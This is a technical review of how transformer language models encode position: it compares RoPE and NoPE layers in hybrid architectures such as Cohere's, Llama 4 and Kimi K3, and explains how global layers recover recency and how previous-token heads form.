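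On short texts, the hybrid did better on seven of nine benchmarks, including MMLU (59.5 against 57.5) and the mathematics test GSM8K (42.7 against 40.9). It did worse on ARC-Easy (82.5 against 84.6) and slightly worse on SAT mathematics. The hybrid did not show the general weakness of the all-NoPE model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the RoPE layers, which can provide positional information to the NoPE layers.

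On long texts the gap was larger. RULER has a set of retrieval tasks, harder than finding a single needle, and a set of questions about long documents:

| Text length | Retrieval, RoPE | Retrieval, hybrid | Questions, RoPE | Questions, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.6 | 96.1 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| 16K | 94.4 | 96.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 32K | 95.1 | 94.9 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| 64K | 89.1 | 92.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
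| 128K | 83.0 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 256K | 57.1 | 74.8 | 30.0 | 42.5 |

Neither model had trained on texts longer than 128K, so the last row tests extrapolation. The hybrid leads by 17.7 points there, but it was already well ahead at 128K, so its advantage is not limited to lengths beyond those seen in training. On the simple needle test, both models scored 9.99 at 128K, but at 256K the hybrid scored 9.97 and the other model 8.25.

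The hybrid also trained about 50% faster at 64K tokens and nearly twice as fast at 128K. It took 44% less time to respond to an input of 132K tokens, and almost 70% less for 990K.

These results strongly support the combined design, but the final comparison changed both the window and the global encoding. A hybrid with RoPE in its global layers would have shown how much NoPE contributed. Liu and colleagues later made that comparison in their smaller hybrids and found that removing RoPE from the global layers helped on long texts, so at least part of Cohere's gain probably comes from NoPE.

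### Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models with a similar design, Scout (109 billion parameters) and Maverick (about 400 billion). Meta calls the design iRoPE. The "i" stands for "interleaved" and also refers to the long-term goal of "infinite" context. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256K tokens and advertises a context of 10 million tokens, about 40 times as long.

In Llama 4, every fourth layer is a global layer with NoPE, according to Hugging Face (2025). The other three use RoPE and divide the text into fixed chunks of 8,192 tokens, whereas Cohere uses a sliding window. Chunking reduces computation further because a token attends to half a chunk on average, about 4,096 tokens, but the first tokens in each chunk have almost no context.

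The configuration in Hugging Face's documentation, which matches Scout, has 48 layers, so 12 are global. Each layer stores 4 KiB of keys and values per token at 16-bit precision. For 10 million tokens, the global layers need about 490 GB and the local layers little more than 1 GB. If all 48 layers were global, the cache would need almost 2 TB.

Llama 4's local layers have a rotary base of 500,000. According to Llama Stack's *fix*, a correction to Meta's code for running the models, only Scout also rescales its rotations by a factor of 16. This affects the 29 of 64 pairs in each head with wavelengths above 8,192 tokens. These pairs already turn less than once within a chunk, and rescaling limits them to at most about 22 degrees. Their contribution to the score is then almost the same at every distance, so Scout's local heads are close to p-RoPE with a little over half of the pairs rotating.

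### Scaling the queries of NoPE layers

Removing RoPE from the global layers avoids unfamiliar rotation angles, but attention is still diluted in longer texts, so a relevant token needs a larger lead in score to keep its weight. This may partly explain why the RULER score of Cohere's hybrid falls from 96.1 at 8K tokens to 74.8 at 256K.

Meta's remedy is to sharpen attention as the text gets longer. In vLLM's code for Llama 4, each NoPE layer multiplies the query at position i, counting from 0, by

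c(i) = 1 + 0.1 · ln(1 + ⌊(i + 1) / 8192⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The factor is exactly 1 for the first 8,191 tokens, so short texts are unaffected. It is 1.07 for the next 8,192 tokens, 1.28 at the 131,072nd token and 1.71 at the ten-millionth. Because a score is the product of a query and a key, all scores for that query grow by the same factor, and so do the differences between them.

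If one relevant token scores 10 points above n other tokens, which all score equally, its attention weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n).

| Tokens visible | Weight without scaling | Weight with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 8,191 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 131,072 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 10 million | 0.002 | 0.73 |

The compensation is almost perfect here because the lead is 10 points. Scaling raises a lead of m points by 0.1 · m · ln(1 + ⌊(i + 1)/8192⌋). With m = 10, this is almost exactly the logarithm of the growth in the number of tokens, which is the increase needed to keep the weight constant. Scaling doesn't raise smaller leads enough to do this. The weight of a token that leads by 5 points falls from 0.018 among 8,191 tokens to 0.005 among 131,072, though without scaling it would fall to 0.001.

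The scaling factor depends only on the query's position, so it carries no information about the distance to any key and cannot change which key scores highest. The RoPE layers do not need it because they attend to at most 8,192 tokens. Meta applies the scaling at inference and presents it as a way to generalize to longer texts. The learned sharpening factor in Wang and colleagues' AdaRoPE serves the same purpose.

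There is little public evidence for Llama 4's design. Meta reports that Scout can find specific passages hidden in long texts and predicts code well across 10 million tokens, but it has not published comparisons with and without NoPE layers or query scaling. Scores on MTOB, which tests translation of a rare language using a grammar book in the prompt, raise some doubt about how well the models use extra text. For translation from English, Hugging Face lists Scout at 42.2 with half of the book and 39.7 with all of it, and Maverick at 54.0 and 50.8. Scores for translation into English were about the same with half of the book as with all of it. The lower scores may not be due to the encoding, since long texts can be hard to use for many reasons.

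### Later models with NoPE global layers

Several other developers have adopted NoPE global layers, usually one in four, but they differ in what they put between them.

| Model | Released | Other layers | Reach of the other layers | Source of position in the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B (Cohere) | December 2024 | 3 per global layer | 4,096-token window | RoPE |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 3 per global layer | 8,192-token chunks | RoPE, base 500,000 |
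| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | July 2025 | 3 per NoPE layer | Whole text | RoPE |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | About 3 per global layer | Whole text, through a fixed-size memory | Order of updates to the memory |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | October 2026 | 3 per global layer | 2,048-token window | RoPE, base 500,000 |

SmolLM3 has no local layers. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, it leaves RoPE out of every fourth layer, so it resembles Cohere's alternating model before the sliding window was added. Raschka also lists Cohere's Tiny Aya and Arcee's Trinity among the models that use RoPE in sliding-window layers and NoPE in global ones.

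*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a consumer computer. Its global layers rely on positional information from the surrounding local layers, which the team says makes the model easier to extend to longer texts. The report's text gives three local layers for each global one, but its summary table shows two. Three is more likely because the model's 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not groups of three.

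Kimi K3 does not use RoPE in any layer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 24 global layers. According to SemiAnalysis, every fourth layer is global, as is the last one. A KDA layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead of storing a key and value for each token. It updates this memory at every token, while learned gates make older contents fade. The result depends on the order of the tokens, so the layer picks up position without an explicit encoding, as SGLang's *Kimi K3* explains. The layer also favours recent tokens to the extent that the gates let old ones fade, and in this respect it serves the same purpose as a RoPE layer with a window.

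Moonshot had another reason to choose NoPE. Kimi K3's global layers store a compressed vector c for each token and multiply it by a matrix W to get the key. Without rotation, q · (Wc) equals (Wᵀq) · c, so a head can transform its query q once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. A rotation between W and the query would vary with distance, so the head could not use the same transformed query for every token. Raschka notes that an earlier Moonshot report lists this kind of faster generation as a benefit of NoPE, along with not having to retune RoPE for longer texts.

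In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, whose 24 global layers select up to 2,048 tokens for each query and attend only to those. The layers can select any earlier token, so they keep their full range, but the softmax covers at most 2,048 tokens. This should reduce attention dilution, which Llama 4 addresses by scaling queries instead, provided that the selection finds the right tokens.

The RoPE base of 500,000 in Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer is 50 times the 10,000 that did best in Cohere's experiments. Two features of those experiments help reconcile the choices. Cohere compared bases in a model without a window, where a larger base let the RoPE layers attend to distant tokens. A window or chunk prevents this at any base. Cohere also changed the base only at fine-tuning, after the model had trained with 10,000.

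A larger base may even be useful within a short window. Muse Glimmer's heads have 64 rotary pairs. With a base of 500,000, 29 of them turn less than 90 degrees over its 2,048-token window and can match content at any distance within it, compared with 14 for a base of 10,000. But the larger base reduces the number of pairs that complete a full turn within the window from 41 to 29. Karypis and colleagues' results on short texts also favour the larger base. No one appears to have published the direct test, which would train hybrids with NoPE global layers and different local bases from the start.

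### Disagreement over QK normalization

Cohere removed QK-Norm because it hurt retrieval, while Meta and Google DeepMind kept it in Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4. Cohere's main evidence is the 8B model with RoPE, whose needle-in-a-haystack score at 65K tokens dropped from 9.82 to 7.93 with QK-Norm. Yang and colleagues also point out that Command R did better on long texts than the much larger Command R+, although those models also differ in ways other than normalization.

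They found that QK-Norm spreads attention more thinly. At 8K tokens, the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread, was 6.0 without QK-Norm and 10.7 with it. At 128K tokens, it was 7.6 without QK-Norm and 14.1 with it. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, the spread at 128K was equivalent to an equal split among about 200 tokens without QK-Norm and 18,000 with it.

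The cause is that normalization limits the attention score. Without it, a head can make a match stand out by lengthening the query or key. In the simplest form of normalization, every query and key in a head of dimension d has length √d, so the score can't exceed √d, which is 11.3 when d is 128. If the irrelevant keys point in random directions, a perfect match then gets at most 86% of the attention among 8,192 tokens and 27% among 131,072. Learned weights in the normalization can raise the limit, but the same weights apply to every token, so a head still can't single out one key by making it longer.

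By this reasoning, normalization should do little harm in layers that attend to only a few thousand tokens, and Llama 4 Scout uses it in those layers. The vLLM code applies it to the RoPE layers but not to the NoPE layers. Scout normalizes queries and keys after rotating them, while Cohere normalized them before, but the order is unlikely to matter much because rotation does not change their length.

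Gemma 4 is harder to reconcile with Cohere's result because it normalizes in its global layers as well. Khan and colleagues found that normalization prevented the sudden jumps in loss they saw when training NoPE models, so there may be a tradeoff between stable training and sharp retrieval at long range. Cohere's hybrid trained on 5 trillion tokens without normalization, so stability at that size does not depend on it. Cohere tested normalization only in a model with RoPE in every layer, so whether it would have weakened the hybrid's NoPE layers remains untested.

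## How global layers without an encoding still tell near from far

A NoPE layer can favour recent tokens only if its input vectors already contain positional information. In a model with NoPE in every layer, that information can come only from the causal mask. In hybrids, it also comes from the short windows of the local layers, and this signal does not fade in long texts.

### Position from the causal mask alone

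In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no positional encoding and found them nearly as good as models that had one. On the Pile, a large collection of English text, the largest reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with a learned vector for each position and 12.51 for the best encoding they tried. The model without an encoding still relied on word order, since its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11 when they shuffled the tokens before the one it had to predict.

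Haviv and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that read a token's vector and predict its position among 1,024. The probes did no better than chance on the first layer, but positional information was clear within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes were about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. The researchers suggest that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. Consistent with this, a model trained to fill in hidden words, which had no causal mask, failed to learn without an encoding. Its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 with one.

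*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model could work out token positions without an encoding. Suppose the text begins with a start token. A head in the first layer gives every token the same key, so all of them get equal attention. It gives the start token a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0. At position i, counting from 1, the head's average is then 1/i. The MLP can convert 1/i into i, which puts the position into the residual stream. A head in a later layer can then use the query (1, −i) for the token at position i and the key (j, 1) for the token at position j. Their dot product is j − i, so the score falls by 1 for each token of distance.

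This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with strong positional biases. Models with an explicit encoding learned biases towards both ends of the sequence, while a model with only the causal mask learned a bias towards the beginning. If the mask let models imitate any encoding in practice, the mask-only model should have learned both biases.

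Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *Behind RoPE*, they prove that the causal mask can produce scores that favour nearby tokens, even without learned parameters. The two findings may be compatible. The scores within a layer can favour nearby tokens while the earliest tokens gain influence over many layers, because every later token averages them in.

### Why this signal fades

Counting tokens by averaging becomes less precise as the text gets longer. The value of 1/i, where i is the token's position, changes by 0.009 between the 10th and 11th tokens but by only a millionth between the 1,000th and 1,001st.

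*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effect that needs no start token. In a newly initialized model, attention is spread almost evenly, so a head's output at position i is an average of i unrelated vectors. These vectors cancel more as their number grows, and the variance of the output is proportional to 1/i. The variance halves between positions 10 and 20 but falls by only 2% between positions 500 and 510. Chi and colleagues use this slowing decline to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes became less accurate further into the text. In a trained model, they found the same decline in the lowest layer, but higher layers departed from it.

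Zuo and colleagues looked at the similarity between vectors instead of their size. For each token, they took pairs of earlier tokens and checked how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. Chance would give 50%. In their small trained models, the figure was close to 50% before the first layer, 80–95% after it and 96–99% after the third. It was also high in untrained models, so the pattern comes from the causal mask rather than training. By the last layer, vector size was a much poorer guide to position than similarity in three of the four tasks.

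These inputs had at most 32 tokens, and Dawes and colleagues show why the pattern becomes hard to use in longer texts. With even attention, the outputs at positions 1,000 and 990 are averages that share 99% of their terms. Write Δ for the lag. If the later output averages n unrelated vectors, its cosine similarity to the output Δ tokens earlier is

√((n − Δ) / n).

At a lag of 10, this is 0.71 for n = 20, 0.995 for n = 1,000 and 0.9994 for n = 8,000. In a long text, almost all the outputs within reach look the same.

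A trained all-NoPE model can do better than this by spreading its attention unevenly, but without a positional encoding it is slow to learn to do so.

### RoPE and NoPE heads on constant input

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, explain the slow start using a text that repeats one token. In a NoPE model, every position in this text has the same vector, so each query has the same score with every key, and a head at position i gives each visible token a weight of exactly 1/i. Changing the query and key matrices doesn't change these weights, so the matrices receive no gradient from the text. In a RoPE head, rotation makes the scores vary with lag even though the tokens are identical, so attention is uneven and depends on the query and key matrices.

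When all the tokens in a text are identical, a RoPE head's output is also the same at every position, because an average of identical values is that same value whatever the weights. The text therefore gives the head's query and key matrices no training gradient. The head can still attend by distance, but this doesn't change what it adds to the residual stream. In a hybrid, the local RoPE layers would pass no positional information to the global NoPE layers, because they can do so only if the tokens differ in content.

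The tokens in ordinary text differ, but their vectors start out close together in a new model. Gelberg and colleagues prove that this near-uniformity persists in a NoPE model. If the vectors initially differ by at most a small amount ε, then with high probability the differences between vectors, any preference for particular positions, and the gradients that could create such a preference are each at most a constant times ε in every layer. The constants do not depend on the length of the text. In their measurements at the start of training, the gradients that would lead a head to attend to the current or preceding token were far smaller with NoPE than with RoPE, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

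In models with half a billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens, NoPE had a higher loss than RoPE throughout training. Another model, DroPE, was trained with RoPE for 14 billion tokens, then for another 2 billion with RoPE removed from every layer. It matched the perplexity of the model that kept RoPE and beat the one trained without it from the start. This shows that NoPE weights that perform as well as RoPE exist at the training length, but are hard to reach from a random start.

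### How a window makes neighbouring vectors similar

The fading comes from averaging over the whole text. Dawes and colleagues argue that hybrids avoid it because a sliding-window layer always averages over the same number of tokens.

In the simplest case, a head spreads its attention evenly over a window of w tokens whose vectors are unrelated. Two outputs Δ tokens apart are then averages of w vectors each, of which they share w − Δ. With w = 64, neighbouring outputs share 63 vectors, and outputs two tokens apart share 62. Their cosine similarity is

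1 − Δ/w for lags below w, and 0 for longer lags.

This triangular profile does not depend on position in the text. The table compares it with the formula for a global layer.

| Lag | Local layer, w = 128 | Global layer at token 1,000 | Global layer at token 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.922 | 0.995 | 0.9994 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.992 |

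Between lags 1 and 128, the similarity falls by 0.99 in the local layer but by only 0.008 in the global layer at token 8,000.

Learned attention is uneven, and the vectors entering a layer may already be related. To cover these cases, Dawes and colleagues use the lagged cross-moment matrix G(Δ), which shows how the coordinates of tokens Δ places apart vary together. They scale each token's vector to length 1. The entry Gₐᵦ(Δ) is then the product of coordinate a of the later token and coordinate b of the earlier one, averaged over many pairs of tokens Δ apart. The diagonal entries add up to the average cosine similarity between the paired tokens.

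Suppose a local head gives an average weight of αᵣ to the token at lag r, and let A be the product of its output and value matrices. The cross-moment matrix after the head is then approximately

G_out(Δ) ≈ A · [Σₖ g(k) · G_in(Δ − k)] · Aᵀ, where g(k) = Σᵣ αᵣ · αᵣ₊ₖ.

The factor g(k) measures how much the head's attention pattern overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by k tokens. When the head attends evenly across the window, g(k) is the triangle again. For any attention pattern, g(k) is zero once the shift reaches w, so the window limits how wide the smoothing can be, and learned attention can make it narrower. A head that attends to a single lag does not smooth, because its pattern has no overlap with a shifted copy.

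The formula applies again in each local layer, which receives vectors that earlier layers have smoothed. Twelve local layers with 128-token windows can create similarity between vectors up to 12 × 127 = 1,524 tokens apart, although most of it is between vectors much closer together.

### Through the rest of the layer

The similarity must survive several more steps before it can affect a global layer.

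The model first adds the head's output to the residual stream. If the stream held unrelated vectors of the same length as the output, this would roughly halve the similarity at every lag. The addition also relates tokens in a new way, because each token's vector now contains both its own content and a transformed copy of what its local heads read. If a local head gives most of its weight to the token three places back, the copy matches the original at exactly that lag. This signal can be much sharper than the triangular profile.

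Normalization then rescales each vector to a standard length, which leaves cosine similarity unchanged. The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can change the similarity. Vectors in the residual stream usually share a common component that makes them all similar, regardless of the distance between their tokens. If the learned factors shrink this component, distant tokens become less similar and the contrast with nearby ones grows.

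If one pair of inputs to a wide MLP with random weights is more similar than another pair, its outputs are at least as similar as the other pair's, provided that neither pair of inputs has negative similarity. The MLP therefore preserves the order of the profile, although it may change the shape. Training can alter the MLP in any direction, so this is guaranteed only before training.

To see what happens in a trained model, Dawes and colleagues measured the recency gap, here the cosine similarity at lag 1 minus that at lag 4,096, before and after each step. They used a 350-million-parameter hybrid with 12 local and 12 global layers and a 128-token window. On average:

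- Local attention widened the gap most, and global attention widened it a little.
- Normalization widened the gap and made distant tokens less similar.
- Adding an output to the stream narrowed the gap compared with the output alone, and so did the MLPs. Both made distant tokens more similar.

These effects largely cancelled within each block, and the global attention and MLP blocks left the incoming profile mostly intact.

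### From similarity to attention scores

A global layer can use this pattern only if its queries and keys respond to it. For a head of dimension d with query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K, let

M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d.

The average score between tokens at lag Δ is then

s̄(Δ) = Σₐ Σᵦ Mₐᵦ · Gₐᵦ(Δ).

Here G comes from the head's input vectors, without scaling them to length 1. The formula multiplies each entry of the cross-moment matrix by the matching entry of M and adds up the products. If M were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the average score would rise with the similarity of the vectors, so nearby tokens would score higher. With other choices of M, the scores could lack this pattern or show the opposite one.

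At the start of training, M is random and its entries average zero, so the scores don't consistently favor nearby tokens, even though those tokens' vectors are already similar. If this account is correct, the scores should begin to favor nearby tokens only during training.

A head that noticeably favors recent tokens can still attend to distant ones. Suppose a head attends over 8,192 tokens and adds 2 to the scores of the latest 128, with all scores otherwise equal. Those 128 tokens then get about 10% of the attention instead of 1.6%, and the other 90% still goes to earlier text.

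### Experiments on small hybrids

Dawes and colleagues trained hybrids of 120 and 350 million parameters on 12 and 24 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192. Local and global layers alternated one for one, and the window ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The global layers always used NoPE. The local layers used RoPE in one set of models and NoPE in another, so the second set had no explicit positional encoding. They also trained all-global NoPE models for comparison. They measured similarities and scores on textbook chapters at every lag from 1 to 4,096.

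Before training, the first layer behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. In the global version, outputs grew more similar further into the text, until most lags were indistinguishable. With a 128-token window, similarity fell with distance across the window and then levelled off. This pattern was the same early and late in the text.

During training, the recency gap in the residual stream grew quickly, then shrank somewhat but stayed above its initial level. It was also larger in deeper layers. The global layers' scores depended only weakly on distance at first but soon became higher for recent tokens, as the account predicts. This difference was about the same in all global layers after the first few.

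The effect of the window depended partly on whether the local layers had RoPE:

| Measurement | RoPE in local layers | NoPE in local layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recency gap in the residual stream | Wider with smaller windows | Wider with smaller windows, with a stronger effect |
| Recency gap in the global layers' scores | Nearly the same for all windows | Extreme values in both directions with large windows |
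| Loss | Lower with smaller windows | Lower with smaller windows, and training collapsed with large ones |

Neighbouring passages of real text often share a topic, which could make their vectors similar regardless of the windows. To control for this, Dawes and colleagues repeated the measurements on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The gap in the residual stream still existed before training and grew during it. Smaller windows again widened the gap in the models without RoPE, but the result was inconclusive in those with RoPE. The global layers also gave recent tokens higher scores less consistently than on real text.

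The account also applies to KDA, the gated linear layer with a fading memory in Kimi K3. If each past token's contribution shrinks by a factor λ at every step, two outputs Δ tokens apart have a similarity of about λ^Δ. With λ = 0.99, the similarity falls to one half at a distance of 69 tokens, anywhere in the text. In hybrids of KDA and global NoPE layers, Dawes and colleagues again found that the KDA layers widened the gap in the residual stream and that later NoPE layers learned to favour recent tokens.

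### Relative position without absolute position

Dawes and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Puvvada and colleagues trained probes to predict each token's absolute position from the residual stream. The probes succeeded in models whose layers were all global NoPE layers but failed in hybrids that combined such layers with sliding windows.

This may be because an average over the whole text changes with the number of tokens in it, so it contains a trace of absolute position. An average over the last 128 tokens has the same statistics at token 1,000 as at token 8,000, so it relates neighbouring vectors to each other but contains no information about how far into the text they are.

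But this can't be the full explanation, because the global layers of a hybrid also have a causal mask and could in principle count from the start token as Kazemnejad and colleagues describe. If the probes failed because the models lack this information, training did not develop the ability to count, perhaps because the local layers already supplied enough positional information. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information may be present in a form the probe could not read.

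### How well the evidence supports the account

The claim that windows make neighbours similar is well supported. It follows from simple arithmetic, and the effect appears before training, on random tokens, at both model sizes and with two kinds of local layer.

It is less certain that this similarity makes the global layers favour recent tokens. With RoPE in the local layers, smaller windows widened the gap in the residual stream but hardly changed the gap in the scores. The gap in the stream also grew with depth, while the gap in the scores stayed level. These results do not contradict the account, because training could compensate by adjusting M, but they mean that the size of one gap does not predict the size of the other. A more direct test would remove the similarity pattern from the residual stream of a trained model and check whether the global layers stop favouring recent tokens.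 Dawes and colleagues do not report such a test.

The lower loss with smaller windows is also hard to interpret. Dawes and colleagues say their comparison cannot isolate the contribution of recency, because changing the window also changes what else the local layers can do. Cohere's experiments suggest that a smaller window may also help by keeping irrelevant distant material out of the residual stream. Either effect, or both, could lower the loss.

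Dawes and colleagues take the more striking result, the collapse of the models without RoPE, as a sign that a model cannot learn language well if its architecture provides too weak a recency signal. However, Haviv and colleagues trained models with no windows or positional encoding, and these learned almost as well as ordinary ones. Their sequences had at most 2,048 tokens, so the longer texts in the newer experiments may account for part of the difference. Training instability could be another cause. Khan and colleagues saw the loss jump and never recover in some NoPE models, and the extreme scores in the collapsed hybrids would also fit that explanation.

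Dawes and colleagues also suggest that a signal independent of text length helps hybrids handle texts longer than their training texts. They have not tested this link, and results from other hybrids are mixed. In *Online Vector Quantized Attention*, Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained a hybrid with local RoPE layers and global NoPE layers on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and it retrieved stored items almost perfectly from texts of 48,000. Gelberg and colleagues tested a small model of Cohere's design at twice its training length on a harder task, finding one of several hidden items. It succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 36.2% for their all-NoPE model and 41.6% for DroPE. So a stable recency signal does not by itself ensure good retrieval in longer texts.

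### How finely the signal resolves distance

The triangular profile separates near from far but is too smooth to identify an exact distance. With a 128-token window, the idealized similarity is 0.992 at lag 1 and 0.984 at lag 2. To give the token at lag 1 ten times the weight of the one at lag 2, a head would have to scale this difference of less than 0.01 up to 2.3, and its attention scores would then span almost 300 across the window. Even then, the head would give more weight to the current token than to the preceding one, because similarity is highest at lag 0.

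The similarity profile also flattens outside the window. Stacked layers extend the range over which similarity falls, but at some distance it stops falling, and a global head can no longer use it to tell a token 5,000 places back from one 50,000 back.

Many released hybrids have windows larger than the 128 tokens used in most of these measurements. If attention were spread evenly over a 4,096-token window like Cohere's, the similarity would fall by only 0.024 between lags 1 and 100. However, local heads with RoPE can concentrate on a few nearby tokens, which makes the similarity fall faster with lag than the window alone would. This may be part of why RoPE in the local layers remains useful even when the global layers don't use it.

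Llama 4's fixed chunks should produce a different pattern, which Dawes and colleagues did not study. With even attention, each token averages over everything since the start of its chunk, so similarity within a chunk fades as it does in a global layer. Near the end of an 8,192-token chunk, outputs 10 tokens apart would have a similarity of 0.999. Outputs on opposite sides of a boundary would average over entirely different tokens, even if they were adjacent. A global layer that relied on this signal could treat nearby tokens on opposite sides of a boundary as far apart, unless RoPE in the local layers or information from earlier global layers corrected for it.

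The copy of a token that a local head leaves in the residual stream is a sharper trace, and it could mark an exact lag. But a global head can use the copy only by matching it to the original, so it can confuse tokens with the same content. A head that applies RoPE itself can more easily attend to exactly the preceding token, whatever the text.

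## Previous-token heads and the induction circuit

A RoPE head can single out the preceding token far more sharply than a NoPE head can with its recency signal. In a hybrid with RoPE local layers and NoPE global layers, the local layers are therefore the natural place for the first step of an induction circuit.

### How fast rotary pairs pick out one position

Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can attend to the preceding token by showing how to build one. Every token gets the same query. Every token also gets the same key, which is the query turned forward by one token's worth of rotation in each rotary pair. RoPE then turns the query at position i by i steps and the key at position j by j steps, so the key ends up j + 1 steps round. The two line up in every pair when j = i − 1, and the score at lag Δ is

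s(Δ) = Σ Aₖ cos((Δ − 1) · ωₖ),

where ωₖ is the frequency of pair k and Aₖ is the weight the head puts on that pair.

At lag 1 every cosine equals 1. At any other lag the cosine for the fastest pair is below 1, because that pair turns 1 radian per token and no nonzero whole number of radians equals a whole number of turns. Longer query and key vectors increase every weight Aₖ, which widens the gap between the score at lag 1 and the scores at other lags. For texts up to any fixed length, the head can therefore get arbitrarily close to 100% attention on the preceding token. Turning the key by r steps instead of one moves the peak to lag r.

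The proof assumes exact arithmetic and vectors of unlimited length, which real heads don't have. With only the fastest pair, some later lags would score almost as high as lag 1. This pair makes almost exactly 7 turns in 44 tokens, so lag 45 scores only 0.00016 · A₀ less than lag 1. In 710 tokens it makes 113 turns to within a ten-thousandth of a radian, so lag 711 is practically indistinguishable from lag 1. Adding the second-fastest pair removes the near-tie at lag 45, because at Gemma 3's local base of 10,000 that pair is almost exactly half a turn out of line there.

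*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how finite precision affects such a head. For a single pair, it defines a certified range as the longest text in which the target still outscores every other position by a margin that survives rounding. The analysis covers global attention, where longer texts add more lags, and beyond the certified range one of these may score too close to the target. A sliding-window layer has no lags beyond its window, so by the same reasoning a head that works across a 1,024-token window should keep working however long the text gets.

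### The peak in Gemma's local and global layers

How sharp the peak is depends on the frequencies. If every pair has a weight of 1, the score falls between lag 1 and lag 2 by

Σ (1 − cos ωₖ).

The drop from lag 1 to lag 0 (the token itself) is the same. The table gives this drop for the Gemma designs, along with the share of attention the preceding token would get if only position affected the scores.

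| Layer | Rotating pairs | Drop from lag 1 to lag 2 | Attention on the preceding token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, local (base 10,000) | 128 | 3.6 | 95% |
| Gemma 3, global (base 1 million), before rescaling | 128 | 2.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 3, global, rescaled by a factor of 8 | 128 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B, global, assuming no rescaling | 64 | 4.7 | 98% |

Rescaling reduces sharpness far more than the larger base does. In a rescaled Gemma 3 global head, lags 0 and 2 each get 16% of the attention, barely less than lag 1. To restore a drop of 3.6, the head would have to make all its weights almost 90 times larger.

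Gemma 4's global head comes out sharpest, although only a quarter of its pairs rotate. It has twice as many pairs as a Gemma 3 head, spaced twice as densely over the same range of frequencies. The pairs that Gemma 4 leaves unrotated would have rotated slowly and contributed almost nothing to a one-token difference. By this calculation, Gemma 4's global layers could hold good previous-token heads without relying on the local layers for them.

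Trained heads do not weight the pairs equally, so these figures are useful for comparing the designs but not for predicting a real head's attention. The 16 fastest pairs account for about 90% of the drop in Gemma 3's local layers. A head can therefore do nearly as well by concentrating its weight on them, and the positional heads in trained models rely mostly on fast pairs.

### The previous-token head in Gemma 7B

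Barbero and colleagues looked for their construction in Gemma 7B, an early Gemma model that has no local layers and uses RoPE with base 10,000 in every layer. Most of its heads hardly use the fast pairs, but two heads in the first layer have large components in them. Both are positional heads. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends from each token to the preceding one.

If a head followed the construction exactly, its score at the target would equal the product of the query's and key's lengths, the maximum possible. For the seven tokens after the start marker in one text, the previous-token head reached 18 to 45% of this maximum. Heads that attend to their own token reached 70 to 90%. Barbero and colleagues expected a gap because a previous-token head has to learn the right rotation between query and key in every pair of dimensions, while the other heads only have to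 make the two equal.

The head still works. The preceding token scored between 14 and 35, and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. The gap was always at least 10 points, enough to reduce the current token's attention to itself to almost nothing.

Another head in Gemma 7B combines position with content. It attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, as in "I'm", and otherwise to the start marker. Fast pairs make the head favor an apostrophe only in the preceding position, while one slow pair, which turns only a quarter of the way around over 8,000 tokens, makes the start marker the default. The slow pair adds about 1.6 points to the start marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from every other token's. Even with this penalty, an apostrophe in the preceding position scores about 7 in total, against about 2 for the start marker.

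### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

Previous-token heads are one case of a wider pattern, in which a head attends to the token a fixed number of positions back. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this pattern in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. The name "slash" comes from the diagonal line that appears when attention is plotted with queries down the side and keys along the top. They count a head as slash-dominant at lag Δ if it gives at least 10% of its attention, on average, to the token Δ positions back. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens and left out the first four positions, which often act as attention sinks.

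Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all have such heads at lags below 5. To test whether the pattern depends on the text's meaning, Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens. Most heads kept more than half of their average attention at the target lag, and in many, that attention stayed the same or rose. Induction also works on random sequences, so its first step cannot depend on meaning.

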